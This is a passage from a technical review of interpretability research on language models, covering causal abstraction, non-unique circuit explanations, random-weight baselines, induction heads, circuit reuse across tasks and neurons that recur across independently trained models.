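On the inputs 1, 2 and 4, $S$ is 3 and the output is 12. On the inputs 3, 5 and 1, $S$ is 8. If we run the algorithm on the first inputs but replace $S$ with its value from the second, it outputs 8 × 4 = 32. In the network, the first inputs give $h_1 = 7$ and $h_2 = -1$. To change $S$ to 8 while keeping $c$ at 4, we set $h_1$ to 12 and $h_2$ to 4. The network then outputs (144 − 16)/4 = 32, the same as the algorithm.

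Patching the neurons one at a time would not have revealed this. Replacing only $h_1$ with its value from the second inputs gives 20, and replacing only $h_2$ gives 0. The network represents $S$ along a direction that combines both neurons.

The test can also exclude algorithms. Another algorithm for the same output multiplies $a$ by $c$ and $b$ by $c$, then adds the results. The two neurons cannot contain $a \times c$, because the inputs $(a, b, c) = (1, 2, 4)$ and $(2, 1, 4)$ give identical values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ but different values of $a \times c$. So the network does not use this second algorithm, even though both always give the same output.

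In a real network, researchers repeat the exchange over many pairs of inputs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, which is how often the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. They also have to find the map, usually by training it.

### When the map does the work

The freedom to choose a map turns out to be a serious problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map may be as complicated as one likes, one can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. Roughly, the activations then contain enough information to work out any variable of any algorithm, and a sufficiently elaborate map can do the working out itself. (The two-neuron network escapes because it gives some different inputs the same activations,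 which large layers rarely do.)

Experiments support this. Sutter and colleagues tested untrained language models from the Pythia family, with random weights, on identifying the indirect object, as in the sentence about Mary and John. With a flexible enough map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100%. They also found maps for the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. Earlier researchers had found that, in smaller networks, the first layer was easier to match to the proposed algorithms than later layers, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

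Most researchers allow only linear maps, like the one in the example above, which keeps the test from being trivial. This restriction assumes that networks encode information linearly, which may be false. Sutter and colleagues cite the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found as evidence that some information is encoded nonlinearly. Researchers who allow only linear maps may therefore miss real mechanisms, while those who allow any map will find ones that do not exist. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance the two risks.

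In their experiments, the maps needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed. The complexity of the map needed may therefore carry information that accuracy alone does not, so it might help to report both. The match between an algorithm and a network would then be a matter of degree, and researchers would still have to decide how complicated a map is allowed to be.

Requiring the boxes in Weiskopf's psychological models to match real parts rules nothing out if any correspondence is allowed. Sutter and colleagues' proof makes this worry precise.

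### Counting the explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations pass the field's usual tests. They chose networks small enough for a program to list the candidate explanations. Their first example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

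They define an explanation as an algorithm, here an arrangement of simple logic gates, and a place in the network where it runs. They compared two ways of searching for explanations. One is to look for a circuit that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then interpret its neurons. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its variables under interventions, as in causal abstraction.

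The first search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 interpretations each. The second search tested only two algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one of them matched perfectly. Both algorithms had matches, so the interventions did not single out either one.

Even a single neuron can easily have two interpretations, which makes it less surprising that one circuit could have hundreds. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of its inputs.

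| Inputs | Activation | Counting 1 and above as "on" | Counting only 2 as "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | off | off |
| 0, 1 | 1 | on | off |
| 1, 0 | 1 | on | off |
| 1, 1 | 2 | on | on |

The neuron is an OR gate with the lower threshold and an AND gate with the higher one. Neighbouring neurons can limit the choice. If the network computes XOR by taking this neuron's activation and subtracting twice that of a second neuron, which is active only for the input 1, 1, then the first neuron has to be OR, because two AND gates cannot produce XOR. Méloux and colleagues checked for this kind of consistency throughout each circuit, and hundreds of interpretations passed.

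Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit with one interpretation. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation.

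Some of these numbers make the disagreement look larger than it is. Adding a useless connection to a working circuit makes another working circuit, so many of the circuits must overlap heavily. Describing the network with logic gates may also impose distinctions that the network doesn't have. The neuron in the table adds its inputs, so calling it OR or AND leaves out part of what it does. With a less restricted vocabulary, one better description might replace several rival interpretations. But the algorithms that matched under interventions are harder to dismiss, because they passed one of the most demanding tests in common use.

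Méloux and colleagues consider several responses to non-uniqueness. One is to accept it and ask only that explanations predict and control behaviour. Another is to add stricter criteria, though preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate in their experiments, and it seems odd to reject a completely different explanation because it has one extra node. They think it might help to use causal abstraction more fully, requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify whatever it omits. They also favour the framework that Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues borrowed from cognitive neuroscience, in which an explanation has to pass many different tests. But they acknowledge that uniqueness may be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions.

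It is an open question whether large models have the same problem. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks it goes away with size should explain why. In their results, networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations per network, at least up to four gates, which gives some hope.

### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods yield plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. The researchers had run so many statistical tests without correcting for their number that some were bound to succeed by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues saw a similar problem with SAEs trained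 on a GPT-2 with random weights. The SAEs had features that scored well on automatic interpretation, but hardly any of those features were stable.

The proposed remedy is a test. Researchers apply their method to the trained network and to $B$ copies with random weights, and calculate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + n}{B + 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of random copies on which the method scores at least as well as on the real one. If 7 out of 100 random copies do, $\hat{p}$ is 8/101, or about 0.08, which would not meet the usual standard of 0.05.

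*Dead Salmons* applies this test to probes, simple models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. On every layer of the language model BERT, a probe could predict whether a film review was positive much better than chance, but not significantly better than on the random copies. When probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. This is probably because much of the information is already in the words and survives random layers. In Pythia-160M, a probe predicted the location of places from their names. It could do much of this before the first layer, and only the later layers clearly improved on a network with random layers.

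This test rules out explanations that would fit anything, but it can't distinguish between two that both fit the trained network and not the random ones. *Dead Salmons* traces some of these cases to redundancy and gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with either unit alone reproduces this behaviour. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the one with both units, but no further preference for simplicity can decide between the two one-unit circuits, because they differ only in which copy they use.

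An intervention shows that the correct circuit here includes both units. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets the first unit to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that leaves out the first unit would output 0. Setting the second unit to 1 instead rules out the other small circuit in the same way. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small are a messier example of the same problem. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate circuits.

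### Choosing among explanations that fit

A supporter of the mosaic view can treat non-uniqueness as a lack of evidence. The two-unit example supports this, since one more kind of experiment reduced three candidates to one. So does the finding that training on several gates left fewer explanations. On this view, researchers should use findings from other grains to exclude more candidates. The weight components should connect the SAE's features, and both should be consistent with what patching shows about the heads. These checks help most when the methods make different assumptions, because two methods that both assume linear features could agree and both be wrong.

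The flat view suggests preferring explanations that recur. If one algorithm for XOR matched nearly every network and another matched only a few, that would be a reason to favour the first. But the flat view is more vulnerable to Sutter and colleagues' result. With unrestricted maps, every algorithm would recur in every network, so universality would be trivially true. Anyone who claims that a pattern recurs must therefore fix the permitted maps before looking at the second network, and check that the pattern does not also appear in random networks. The reappearance of features across SAE runs does not show that they recur across networks, because all 96 of Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs were trained on the same model. It shows that the measurement is repeatable, which is necessary for finding the same feature in two networks.

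A third option, which *Dead Salmons* accepts with conditions, is to allow different explanations for different purposes. Researchers may choose which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors, but once they have chosen, which explanations do best is an objective matter. Craver could agree with much of this, since he thinks a system has different mechanisms for different phenomena. Someone steering a model away from a topic might do well with a large SAE, while someone tracing how it adds numbers might need weight components.

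Different purposes cannot explain all the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues held the purpose fixed and still found explanations that contradicted each other. *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the explanations that have not been ruled out instead of picking one. A team using an SAE might then report a subspace and leave open which directions within it are the features. That is a weaker claim than naming a feature, but other teams could test it against their own results without training the same SAE.

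## Comparisons between tasks within one model

The flat view predicts that some causal patterns explain many behaviours, and these patterns are easiest to look for within a single network. A particular head in layer 9 is the same component whatever the prompt, so researchers don't have to match heads between networks. They still have to show that the head does the same job in different tasks.

### Induction heads

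The best-known candidate for a recurring explanatory pattern in transformers is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, the head raises the score of B.

Suppose a story introduces a character called Tovil Marsk and later mentions "Tovil" again. (Assume that each invented name is one token.) The model can predict "Marsk" using two heads in different layers:

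1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each position to the next. The position of "Marsk" then holds a record that the token before it was "Tovil".
2. At the second "Tovil", the induction head compares the current token with these records. The record at "Marsk" matches, so the head gives that position most of its attention.
3. The induction head copies "Marsk" to the current position, which raises its score as the next token.

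The second head depends on a record that the first has already written, so a one-layer model cannot use this method. The method works for names that never appeared in training, because no step depends on what A and B are.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argue that induction heads might do far more than copy names, and might be responsible for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They measure this improvement by how much lower the model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. To account for most of it, the heads would have to match similar tokens as well as identical ones. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, something like A would then raise the score of something like B.

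The evidence comes from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of heads. Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short period in which induction heads formed and most of its in-context learning appeared. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, in-context learning improved at that time instead. Ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was only correlational, and they acknowledge that something else forming at the same time could explain the correlation.

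Later ablations extend the causal evidence to somewhat larger models, though on a narrow task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on artificial token sequences that they must learn from context, with the output of every induction head set to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. As a control, removing the same number of other heads had little effect. But predicting artificial sequences is close to what induction heads do by definition, so the result doesn't show how much they contribute when a model learns, say, a new style of argument from a few examples.

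*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains why the pattern forms, using a minimal task and a simplified transformer. It proves that training keeps the weights within a 19-dimensional subspace, and finds that only three of those dimensions account for the emergence of an induction head. The time an induction head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length. This is the kind of law about how circuits form that could connect interpretability with learning mechanics.

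Induction heads fit Levy's account well. The same causal structure explains how a model continues a name or a random string, and it supplies a step in the circuit for identifying indirect objects. A weakness is that Olsson and colleagues identify the heads in large models by their behavior on repeated random tokens rather than by their mechanism, so two heads could pass the test and work differently.

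### A circuit used for names and colours

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a whole circuit could recur, not only a pair of cooperating heads. They first found the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model in which it was discovered. They then looked at a task in which the prompt lists coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to name the colour of one of them.

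Merullo and colleagues used path patching, which replaces one head's output and lets the change reach only selected later parts of the model. This separates a head's direct effect on those parts from effects that pass through other heads. Working backwards from the answer, they found similar steps in both tasks. Some heads detect a repeated word ("John" in one task, "pencil" in the other), others carry information about it to the end of the prompt, and mover heads copy the answer.

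The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads, of which 25 (78%) appear in both. The main difference is in the middle step, where three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the wrong answer in the name task, while three "content gatherer" heads steer them towards the right answer in the colour task. The remaining head, a negative mover, lowers the score of the wrong name and does little in the colour task.

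GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention across all the colours and so gave no useful signal. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes.

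The researchers had to know which colours were wrong to do this, so higher accuracy alone would not be very informative. The effect on the mover heads is better evidence. Their attention to the wrong colours fell and their contribution to the answer roughly tripled, as expected from how the two kinds of head interact in the task with names. This part of the circuit kept its causal role in a task where the model was not using it properly.

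Merullo and colleagues conclude that language models may be explainable with a fairly small number of building blocks that serve many tasks, which is close to the flat view. They also note that GPT-2 Small's circuit for comparing numbers shares almost nothing with its circuit for indirect objects. They chose the colour task because they expected it to need steps similar to those for indirect objects, so this one pair cannot establish how much unrelated tasks would share.

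### Six tasks, five models and two sizes of unit

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compare circuits for different tasks within the same model. The tasks are two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. They studied five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. In these models they looked for circuits made of components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and, separately, circuits made of single MLP neurons.

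Patching each unit in turn would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) gives unit $c$ the score

$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top}\,\bar g_c$$

where $a_c(x)$ is the unit's activation on the original prompt and $a_c(x')$ is its activation on a prompt altered to change the answer. The last term, $\bar g_c$, measures how sensitive the right answer's probability is to the activation, averaged over several steps between the two prompts. A second method, relevance patching (RelP), multiplies the same kind of difference by a sensitivity calculated in another way.

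For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani took the highest-scoring 10% of units as that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, contains every unit that appears in at least half of the prompts' circuits. (They also tried other cut-offs.) They then measured three properties:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without a random control set} - \text{accuracy without } S}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

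$$\text{specificity gap} = \text{drop from removing } S - \text{average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits}$$

Reuse is high if different prompts for one task depend on the same units. Necessity is high if removing those units does more damage than removing an equal number of other units of the same kind. The specificity gap is large if a task depends more on its own circuit than on the circuits for other tasks.

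A circuit can do well on the first two measures and fail the third. Suppose that a model solves every addition problem, 80% of them after losing a random control set, and 20% after losing its addition circuit. Necessity is then 0.6. But if removing the circuits for the other five tasks leaves accuracy on addition at an average of 21%, the specificity gap is only one percentage point. The addition circuit is important for addition, but so are all the others. (These numbers are invented.)

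The real results were much like this for components, and very different for neurons.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Li and Subramani found that the same components mattered from one prompt to the next, but with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred across prompts made up only a few percent of any one prompt's circuit. This contrast between components and neurons held when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

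They also measured the overlap between circuits by dividing the number of units that two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of ten units that share five would score 5/15, or 0.33. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23 at the level of components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Anyone comparing published circuits for different tasks needs to check first that both teams used the same method.

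### Why the component circuits overlap

Some of this overlap is unavoidable because there are so few MLP blocks to select from. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is 24 units. On a typical addition problem, nearly all 24 units that EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks. On a hard science question, it selected about 20 blocks and 4 heads. Sets of 24 and 20 blocks drawn from the same 26 must share at least 18, regardless of how the model uses them.

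Removing 24 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks would probably ruin its performance on any task, so a specificity gap near zero is not surprising. The two remaining blocks are also too few to form a control set of the same kind. The results for Llama and Qwen are more informative because their circuits contained a larger share of attention heads and overlapped less. Their specificity gaps with EAP-IG were still between −0.6 and 2.7 points, so the lack of specificity is not limited to Gemma.

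In one of the Llama models, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, whose functions Li and Subramani did not examine. One of the three heads sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which heads often do when they contribute little. Another attended to whatever mattered in the prompt, such as digits in addition and names in the indirect object task. This head may have a general function worth explaining separately, but its presence in the circuits for both tasks doesn't mean that the model uses the same mechanism to add numbers and find names.

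Li and Subramani also removed the parts of each circuit that a second task did not share. For most tasks, this hurt other tasks about as much as the task the parts came from. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when they removed the components found only in its circuit, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%. This agrees with the earlier case studies, which found an unusually clear mechanism for addition.

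Low reuse of neurons could still be compatible with a mosaic, which needs a mechanism stable enough to describe. The "bag of heuristics" account of arithmetic predicts low reuse, because each neuron should matter for some problems and not others. The mechanism could be a stable set of many narrow rules, with each problem using a different selection of them. Counting the neurons that appear in half of all prompts would miss this set.

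Features from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like neurons, rather than combining the advantages of neurons and components. In Gemma 2 2B, the only model Li and Subramani tested this way, average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, compared with at least 91% on every task for components. The specificity gap for features was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy, close to the 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits. Addition again stood out, with 41% reuse for features and 4% for neurons.

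The indirect object task shows that averaging over prompts can discard the features that matter most to the model's answer. Removing the 256 features that recurred across its prompts left the model's accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own most important features instead cut the probability of the correct name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

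Li and Subramani criticise Merullo and colleagues, among others, for treating shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without checking whether every task needs those components. This is a fair objection to the 78% figure, but a weaker one to the experiment on inhibition heads, which tested a predicted effect on particular later heads. Merullo and colleagues also counted only heads, so MLP blocks with general functions cannot have inflated their figure. Li and Subramani accept that reuse could be real and useful to the model, in which case the shared components would be worth studying in their own right. Li and Subramani's models are small by current standards, and none of their tasks requires an answer in several steps, so larger models may separate tasks more cleanly.

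### Several mechanisms under one task name

Researchers who compare tasks assume that each task has one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that the usual procedure would return a single circuit even if there were two. They mixed equal numbers of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box, then searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the circuit's faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the whole model and 0 matches the model with the circuit ablated.

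| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits hardly work on each other's tasks, but the third works on both. The search for the third circuit had combined two mechanisms rather than finding a common one. Only 28% of its connections were in both of the other circuits, while 15% were in the addition circuit alone and 55% in the box circuit alone. This could not be detected from the faithfulness score.

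Rai and colleagues then asked whether this could happen within one task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the relation between question and answer. This gave 136 pairs of variants across three models. For each pair, they tested whether the circuit for one variant was still faithful on the other.

| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
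|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In 93 of the 136 pairs, at least one circuit failed on another version of its own task. Faithfulness depended heavily on an object's position in a list. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

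The totals mostly reflect the task with boxes, which supplied 101 of the pairs. If only one circuit in a pair fails on the other's variant, the result is ambiguous, because one mechanism may contain the other. The seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other variant are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. Still, a published circuit for indirect objects may cover only one phrasing of the task, in which case we would learn little about either task in general by comparing it with a circuit for another task.

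Induction heads perform the repeated-sequence task, and all nine pairs of variants of this task transferred in both directions. The sample is small, with three variants in each of three models, but the evidence for one recurring mechanism is stronger for induction than for the indirect object circuit.

To avoid combining separate mechanisms, Rai and colleagues recommend grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test. This could help both views. Researchers assembling a mosaic need to know which findings concern the same mechanism, and those claiming that a pattern recurs need to identify the pattern.

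### Structures that recur in attribution graphs

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so it does not average over different mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues noticed several recurring structures in their graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. One is a direct connection alongside a longer path. When the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which help produce "Austin", but the "Dallas" features also support "Austin" directly.

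Lindsey and colleagues tested the longer path by intervening on the model's features. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the features for naming a capital mostly unchanged. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features made the model answer "Sacramento".

They point out that the direct and indirect routes together form a coherent feed-forward loop, one of the motifs that Uri Alon's group studied in biology. The interventions support the links in this example, but they don't show that the loop is a significant motif in the model, since the residual stream makes such wiring almost unavoidable. The type of transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues used also makes long direct connections more prominent. The loop may also behave differently from the biological ones. In the coherent loop described earlier, Z needed both inputs and so ignored brief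 signals, whereas here either route can raise the score of "Austin" by itself.

A better candidate is the "default" circuit, in which a response is on by default and recognition turns it off. When Haiku answers a user, features for its role as an assistant activate features for being unable to answer. Features for familiar people or known answers suppress the "unable to answer" features. Features for names in general also activate features for unfamiliar names, unless the model recognises the name.

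This structure implies that if something familiar suppresses the default when the model doesn't have the answer, the model should make one up. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence of this when Haiku recognised a researcher's name and invented a paper. They could also make the model respond as if it knew things it did not, or the reverse, by changing the features for known and unknown answers. But both default circuits concern what the model recognises, so they may belong to a single mechanism. Finding the same arrangement in an unrelated behaviour would be stronger evidence for the flat view.

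Nobody knows how common these structures are, because Lindsey and colleagues did not count them in a random sample of prompts. Their method can also underestimate reuse, because it may split one part of a mechanism into two features that look unrelated.

### A shared workspace

Many mechanisms could also share a common format for information without performing the same operation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, presents evidence for such a format. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain has many specialised processes and a small shared workspace. According to the theory, information in the workspace becomes available to all of these processes, including those used for speech and deliberate reasoning.

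The researchers looked for the model's version by asking which directions in the residual stream make it more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream after the last layer at the same or a later position. The derivative measures how a small change to $h_{\ell,t}$ would alter $h_{\text{final},t'}$. Averaging it over positions and 1,000 varied prompts removes effects specific to one context. Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's final scoring step gives one direction for every token in its vocabulary. This method is called the Jacobian lens. An activation's "J-space" content is the part that can be built from a few of these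 directions.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done" as the counting progressed. Neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

Choosing directions by their average effect on future words guarantees that they relate to words in many contexts, so the evidence that they form a workspace must come from other tests. When the researchers suppressed the J-space content, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They also examined the weights and found that these directions interact with more of the model's components, both before and after them, than other directions do. Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, which behaves like a workspace only in the middle layers.

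The selective damage shows that the J-space is not simply essential to every task, since removing an MLP block that every task needs would harm fluent writing as well as reasoning. The result supports a shared causal role, in which one process makes an intermediate result available and others use it. But the processes might have little else in common. For example, two mechanisms could both use the direction for "Texas", one to name a capital and the other to choose a time zone.

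The researchers do not claim that the model has everything the neuroscientific theory describes, such as separate processors that compete for access through feedback loops. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens. On Levy's view, the workspace would be something like a design principle, which explains why different mechanisms can exchange results but not how each one works.

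### From shared parts to shared roles

Coarse units recur across tasks because each does many things. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so two tasks could both depend on a block without using any of the same neurons. Finding a part in two circuits shows that both tasks need something it supplies, but they may not need the same thing.

To show that a part has the same causal role in different tasks, researchers need to predict how changing it will affect each one. They could test Haiku's feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which is also active when the model works out the year of a journal volume. Suppose they replace it with the feature for 6 and 8 in both prompts. If the feature has the same role in each, the last digit of both answers should change from 5 to 4, and the change should pass through the same later features. If the model is told to repeat the number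 36, the replacement should not affect its answer. If it did, the feature might have a more general connection with numbers.

The choice of tasks also matters, because two tasks can share only a final step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares a task in symbols with one in ordinary language, both with yes-or-no answers. Heads selected on the symbolic task also affected the other, which supports partial reuse. But the heads might weigh evidence in both tasks, or they might only help turn a conclusion into "yes" or "no". To separate these possibilities, researchers could test the heads on the same evidence with a different form of answer, and then on yes-or-no questions that don't require weighing evidence.

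## Comparisons between independently trained models

Researchers who compare two tasks within one model know when they are looking at the same head. In separately trained models, the tenth neuron in a layer of one has no particular connection with the tenth neuron in the same layer of another. Anyone who claims that something recurs across models must therefore decide what counts as the same thing, which could be a neuron, a feature, an algorithm or the geometry of a whole representation (how the model arranges its inputs relative to one another). Two models could run the same algorithm on unrelated neurons, or arrange their inputs alike and then use them differently. Evidence for one kind of recurrence is therefore not automatically evidence for another, and Levy's view requires the kind that involves shared causes.

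### Neurons that recur across random seeds

Recurrence should be easiest to find in models that differ only in their random starting weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, studied five such copies of GPT-2 at each of two sizes. For every neuron in one copy, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations were most strongly correlated with it over 100 million tokens. They then repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other copies. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

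$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

where $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is its correlation with neuron $j$ in copy $m$, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is its correlation with the $j$-th random mixture. If the best matches average 0.8 and the best mixtures average 0.2, the excess is 0.6. The subtraction is important because the best of many thousands of candidates will look fairly similar by luck.

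In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess above 0.5. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues admit that the threshold is arbitrary, but the shares were low even though the models being compared had the same architecture and training data, which should make matches more likely. They conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what networks do.

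The few neurons that did recur were usually easy to interpret. For 18 of the 26 letters, a recurring neuron responded most to the letter by itself and less to tokens that begin with it. Others responded to places in Canada or when the previous token contained a comma. But two neurons can respond to the same inputs and still affect the rest of their networks differently, so these matches do not yet establish the shared causal structure that Levy requires.

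Gurnee and colleagues came closer to meeting it when they examined how neurons affect later parts of the network. In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, neurons that raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years, became increasingly common through the second half of the network. At the very end, neurons that lower such scores outnumbered them. The pattern was largely the same in five Pythia models ranging from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

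They also found "entropy neurons", which seem to control how confident the model is. An entropy neuron adds a large vector to the residual stream, but this vector has almost no direct effect on the scores. The final layer normalisation then shrinks everything in the stream, including the parts that do affect the scores, so the scores move closer together. Fixing one of these neurons at high values in GPT-2 Medium made the model less certain, as expected. GPT-2 Small had a similar neuron, so this causal structure recurs in two models. But a higher activation sometimes made the model more certain, so the full mechanism may be more complicated.

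Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 Small through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one. They compared the copies in pairs, so these figures are not comparable with the earlier 4.16%. They also report that ablating the universal neurons disrupted predictions badly, while ablating all the others changed little. If so, the model hardly needs about 95% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe without an independent check.

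### Features from separate dictionaries

Neurons may match poorly because features are spread over many of them, so comparing features would be fairer. In 2024, Michael Lan and colleagues compared the features that SAEs learn on different language models and, according to Nandan and colleagues, found significant alignment. Junxuan Wang and colleagues compared a transformer with Mamba, an architecture that carries a running state along the text instead of using attention heads. They reported that most features in one model had a similar counterpart in the other, and that the two had analogous circuits for continuing repeated sequences. The circuit result matters more for the flat view because it concerns a causal structure that two different architectures share.

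Feature comparisons have a problem that neuron comparisons do not. Each SAE learns its dictionary from one model, so researchers must pair up the features before they can compare them, usually by checking which ones are active on the same tokens. They have then already selected the pairs for being similar. Mismatches are also hard to interpret, since two SAEs trained on the *same* model share only some of their features. One could train two SAEs on each model as a control. If SAEs on one model shared 40% of their features and SAEs on two models shared 35%, most of the mismatch would come from the SAEs. (These percentages are invented.)

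### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Independently trained models could share the overall arrangement of a representation even if its parts differed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how a language model organises tokens as it develops, and compares four copies trained from different seeds. The researchers found the similarity in large-scale layout astonishing, but a step in the development of one structure occurred in only two of the four copies.

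*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader claim that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on the same representation, a statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences would be two kinds of shadow, and a good enough model of either would recover the same reality.

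To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then counted how many of the ten matched. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all $n$ pairs:

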